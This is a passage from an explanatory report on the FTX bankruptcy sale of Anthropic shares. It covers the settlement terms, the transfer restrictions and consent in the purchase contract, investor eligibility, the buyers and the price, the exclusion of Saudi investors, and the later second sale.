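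Dorsey also overruled all outstanding objections and "reservations of rights". The latter phrase appears alongside objections to the plan, so it may not refer to the right that Adler's clients had kept in February. This makes little difference, because the settlement had already disposed of the claim, and a confirmed plan binds all creditors, including those who voted against it.

In exchange, customers received priority over certain assets connected with the exchanges, a share of the general pool, and interest on what FTX owed them. For most customers this was probably better than a lawsuit over the Anthropic shares, which could have taken years and failed because they couldn't trace their money to the shares. The deal was less attractive to customers who had held cryptocurrency, because the plan still valued their claims at November 2022 prices.

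Dorsey could approve the settlement if its terms were fair and fell "above the lowest point in the range of reasonableness". He did not have to decide who would have won, and a settlement can meet that standard even if the losing side had a good case. Whether customers' deposits had paid for the Anthropic shares remained undecided.

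## The transfer restrictions and the buyers

The court's orders removed the customers' claim to the shares but left Anthropic's own transfer restrictions in place. Prospective buyers had to satisfy the court's procedures, securities law and Anthropic itself, and Anthropic, rather than the court, excluded Saudi investors.

### What "free and clear" left in place

Clifton Bay Investments' contract for the first sale defines "lien" very broadly, to include mortgages, pledges, options, rights of first refusal and any other "restriction". A right of first refusal lets its holder buy shares on the terms an outsider has offered, before the outsider can buy them. Going by this definition alone, a sale free and clear of liens would have ended any such right over FTX's shares.

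The contract then makes an exception for "permitted encumbrances", which are the limits on resale under federal and state securities law and any transfer restrictions in Anthropic's company documents or on the share certificates. The sale therefore ended any lender's or customer's claim on the shares, but not any rule requiring Anthropic's approval for a transfer.

The debtors had good reason to accept this, because they needed Anthropic's help. Few investors would pay $30 a share if Anthropic disputed their right to own the stock. Some bankruptcy judges have refused to enforce rights of first refusal that discouraged bidding, so the debtors might have tried to remove Anthropic's restrictions altogether, but that would have meant fighting the company.

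The contract's list of company documents includes the three investor agreements that Anthropic had restated on 30 January 2024:

- The investors' rights agreement. According to NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2024), a template from the National Venture Capital Association, such agreements most commonly cover access to company information, the right to have shares registered for public sale, and the right to buy into later funding rounds.
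- The right of first refusal and co-sale agreement. A co-sale right lets an investor sell some of its own shares alongside another shareholder who has found a buyer.
- The voting agreement. Shareholders usually promise in it to elect agreed directors and to support a sale of the company once a set majority has approved it.

An agreement titled "right of first refusal" usually requires founders and other key holders to offer their shares to the company and its investors first, while letting the investors sell more freely. The title alone therefore doesn't establish that anyone had such a right over FTX's shares, though Anthropic may have negotiated stricter terms. Nobody seems to have used a right of first refusal against the first buyers, since the sale closed for every share in their contract.

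Anthropic may also have had special rules for competitors or foreign investors. The National Venture Capital Association's template for a first refusal agreement, *Model ROFRA* (2026), defines "Competitor" and refers to section 721 of the Defense Production Act, under which the US government reviews foreign investments for security risks. But some of the template's notes date from October 2025, so it is only a rough guide to what Anthropic's lawyers wrote in early 2024.

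Parts of the paperwork are public. A writer for AI Lab Watch obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an investors' rights agreement was among the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October 2026 listing documents. But companies usually restate that agreement in each funding round, so the 2026 version may differ from the one FTX's buyers joined. Rijo's list of exhibits has no first refusal agreement, and such agreements normally end when a company lists. The public therefore knows that the 2024 agreement existed and that the buyers accepted it, but not who could block a transfer, on what grounds, or how quickly they had to decide.

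### Anthropic's consent

Each buyer accepted all of these documents "as though such Purchaser was an original party thereto", along with side letters and other papers that the list doesn't name. Buyers also had to sign any further papers that Anthropic requested for them to join the agreements. They thereby took on duties beyond the transfer restrictions, such as a promise about how to vote.

The contract required Clifton Bay and the buyer to exchange signed copies of a set of "transfer documents" at closing. These included a three-way agreement with Anthropic, the papers by which the buyer joined the shareholder agreements, and Anthropic's consent to the sale and to the buyer becoming a shareholder.

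However, Article 5, which sets out the conditions for closing, does not include Anthropic's consent. It required that the debtors had filed the sale notice, the judge had entered the sale order, and each side had kept its promises. A party can normally decline to close while a condition remains unmet, but all of these could have been met without Anthropic. If they had been met and Anthropic had refused consent, both sides would have had a duty to complete a sale whose paperwork they could not finish. A buyer's clearest way out would have been to wait for the 20 July cancellation date.

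Clifton Bay promised that the sale would not breach any contract material to the value of the shares. But the promise excluded breaches that would not seriously harm Anthropic's business, and a blocked transfer between two outside investors would be very unlikely to do that.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that Anthropic had already approved the buyers when they signed. Press reports from that day describe the company ruling out certain investors, so it was evidently reviewing potential buyers before the debtors returned to court. Anthropic was not a party to the purchase contract and presumably gave its consent before the closing on 8 April.

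### Who was eligible

The contract has no test of nationality or industry. It does require buyers to be wealthy and to accept most of the risk.

| Requirement | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers to a bidder questionnaire | Court-approved sale procedures | Tells the debtors who is bidding |
| "Accredited investor" status | Securities law test, written into the contract | Supports a private sale without public registration |
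| "Qualified purchaser" status | Investment Company Act test, written into the contract | Limits the sale to investors with large portfolios |
| Buying for its own account, with no plan to redistribute the shares unlawfully | Securities law | Stops a private sale from becoming an unregistered public one |
| Taking the shares "as is" | Contract | Limits complaints about Anthropic's business or prospects |
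| Waiver over undisclosed information | Contract | Protects Clifton Bay if it knew more than the buyer |
| Joining the shareholder agreements | Anthropic's documents, enforced through the contract | Keeps the company's rules in force |

An individual with a net worth of $1 million, not counting their home, can be an accredited investor. A qualified purchaser needs at least $5 million in investments, or $25 million for most institutions. The law mainly uses the higher test for investors in certain private funds, and does not normally require it for shares in an operating company such as Anthropic. The debtors therefore chose, or agreed with Anthropic, to apply a stricter test than the law required.

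Clifton Bay had been an Anthropic investor since 2021 and might have known things the buyers didn't that would lower the price. In the waiver, each buyer acknowledged this and gave up any right to cancel the purchase or claim damages over Clifton Bay's failure to disclose such information. Sellers of private shares often ask for this kind of waiver. It doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, from bringing its own case.

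Clifton Bay could refuse to close with a buyer that had given false answers, but the buyer's promises about its status expired at closing. After that, only securities law and Anthropic's agreements limited what the new owners could do with their shares.

### How pooled money got in

Several buyers were special-purpose vehicles, which are companies or funds that pool money from investors to make one investment. Forge and Hiive, two marketplaces for shares in private companies, each arranged two. Forge's vehicles spent $30.8 million in total, and Hiive's spent $14.5 million.

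At least nine of the 24 entries on the list of buyers appear to have been vehicles of this kind, because their names either include the word "Anthropic" or describe the buyer as one series of a larger company. Together they bought about 3.1 million shares for $93.6 million, or 10.6% of the sale. The actual figure is probably higher, because names such as "GA-IP Opportunities II" also suggest a fund set up for a particular deal.

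Each of the nine spent less than $25 million, so a vehicle that owned only Anthropic shares was too small to be a qualified purchaser on its own. It could still qualify if all its investors did. If the vehicles followed this rule, they lowered the minimum investment but not the wealth requirement. An individual would still have needed $5 million in investments to put in $100,000.

Ordinary savers could still invest indirectly. Six Fidelity funds signed the contract, including technology mutual funds that anyone can buy. A large mutual fund is a qualified purchaser in its own right, regardless of its investors' wealth.

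Pooling also weakened Anthropic's control over its ownership. The list of buyers names the vehicle and often its manager, but not its investors. Those investors may be able to sell their interests in the vehicle while it keeps the Anthropic shares. A restriction on transferring shares applies to such a sale only if its wording covers indirect transfers.

### The buyers and the price

Every buyer in the first round paid $30.0045 a share. The ten largest entries took about 90% of the shares.

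| Buyer | Shares | Cost | Portion of sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment Company (Mubadala) | 16,664,167 | $500.0 million | 56.6% |
| Jane Street Global Trading | 3,332,833 | $100.0 million | 11.3% |
| Fidelity funds | 1,499,775 | $45.0 million | 5.1% |
| HOF Capital AF Growth | 999,850 | $30.0 million | 3.4% |
| GA-IP Opportunities II (Golden Arc and Iron Pine) | 833,208 | $25.0 million | 2.8% |
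| Fund FG-BLU (Forge) | 833,201 | $25.0 million | 2.8% |
| Craig Falls | 666,667 | $20.0 million | 2.3% |
| MW LSVC Anthropic (Manhattan West) | 609,908 | $18.3 million | 2.1% |
| Constitutional AI Governance Fund 2 (Collab LTSE) | 599,910 | $18.0 million | 2.0% |
| G 24A (Goanna Capital) | 500,000 | $15.0 million | 1.7% |
| 14 smaller entries | 2,926,372 | $87.8 million | 9.9% |
| Total | 29,465,891 | $884.1 million | 100% |

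The smaller buyers included three philanthropic organisations, the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which spent $7.5 million in all.

Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, spent as much through its vehicle as FTX had invested in 2021 and got about 2.9% of Anthropic. The purchase also gave it control of the buyers' side of the contract, because the buyers could act jointly with the consent of those taking at least half the shares. For example, Mubadala's vehicle could have agreed with Clifton Bay to cancel the entire deal without asking anyone else.

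The odd price FTX's buyers paid, $30.0045 a share, came from Anthropic's own fundraising. Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists a sale of 4,999,250 new Series D-3 shares for $150 million on 27 March 2024, five days after the FTX contract. That works out to $30.0045 a share, which Forge rounds to $30.00. Investors in Series D-2, another part of the same round, paid 10% less.

Buyers of second-hand shares in private companies often expect a discount. FTX's buyers got none, although their Series B shares were probably worth slightly less than the new Series D-3 shares. This is because preferred stock's priority if the company is sold at a low price usually covers only the original purchase price, which was about $11.23 for Series B and $30.0045 for Series D-3.

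Forge also gives a share price of $30.00 for October 2023, but it values the whole company at $14.55 billion then and $18.4 billion in March 2024. The two valuations reported in the press before the sale, $15 billion and $18.4 billion, may therefore reflect different counts of Anthropic's shares rather than different prices per share.

The debtors gained by pausing their first attempt to sell. In May 2023, Anthropic sold Series C shares at $11.23, about the price FTX had paid. If the debtors had sold at that price in June 2023, they would have recovered only about the $500 million FTX had invested.

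### Why Saudi investors were excluded

On 22 March 2024, the day Clifton Bay signed with the first buyers, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said that Anthropic's executives had cited national security, according to The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out*.

Summaries of the CNBC report differ on how much power Anthropic's founders had. PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei had a right to "challenge" potential investors, while The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* describes a right to reject them. A right to challenge might only have delayed a sale. Both outlets add that the founders were not involved in the fundraising, which the debtors' bankers ran. The purchase contract mentions the company's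 consent but not the founders. But the Amodeis ran the company, so they may have influenced the sale through that consent.

A wealthy Saudi fund could not have obtained Anthropic's agreement to the transfer, even if it had passed every investor test in the contract.

Anthropic appears to have objected specifically to Saudi Arabia, since it let an Abu Dhabi fund take more than half of the first sale. It did not plan to challenge funding from others, according to CryptoRank's *Saudi investors barred from FTX’s Anthropic stake sale over national security concerns*. Neither Anthropic nor CNBC's sources publicly explained why Saudi money was a greater risk than money from Abu Dhabi.

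Voting power was probably not Anthropic's main worry. According to CryptoSlate, CNBC reported that FTX's "class B" shares, presumably meaning the Series B preferred stock, carried no votes. The charter provides for "Non-Voting Preferred Stock", but the passage quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* doesn't state whether this included Series B. If CNBC was right, a Saudi buyer would have had no vote on the company's decisions, but Anthropic could still have worried about access to its information or about depending on a government for future funding.

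Anthropic later took money from another Gulf state. Forge lists the Qatar Investment Authority among the main investors in the September 2025 round, at $140.97 a share. It lists the authority again for February 2026, along with MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Forge names no Saudi state fund among the main investors in the rounds between March 2025 and May 2026.

### The second sale

After the first deal received its separate sale order and closed, Clifton Bay still owned 15,073,349 shares. It sold them in a second round at about $30 each, for just over $452 million, according to an article on Binance's website. The largest buyer, the venture capital firm G Squared, bought 4.5 million shares for about $135 million. FTX had no Anthropic shares left by 1 June 2024, according to CoinGape's *FTX Exchange No Longer Have A Stake In AI Startup Anthropic*.

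Grigera Naón wrongly attributes all $1.34 billion from the two rounds to Jane Street. Jane Street spent $100 million in the first round. Even if it had bought every second-round share that G Squared didn't, it would have spent about $417 million across both rounds, less than a third of the total.

The debtors got no more for these shares by waiting two months, but they would have received more if they had waited longer. In November 2024, less than six months after the second sale, Amazon bought new Anthropic shares for between $50.48 and $56.09 each, according to Forge. At the top of that range, the shares in the second sale would have brought in about $845 million.
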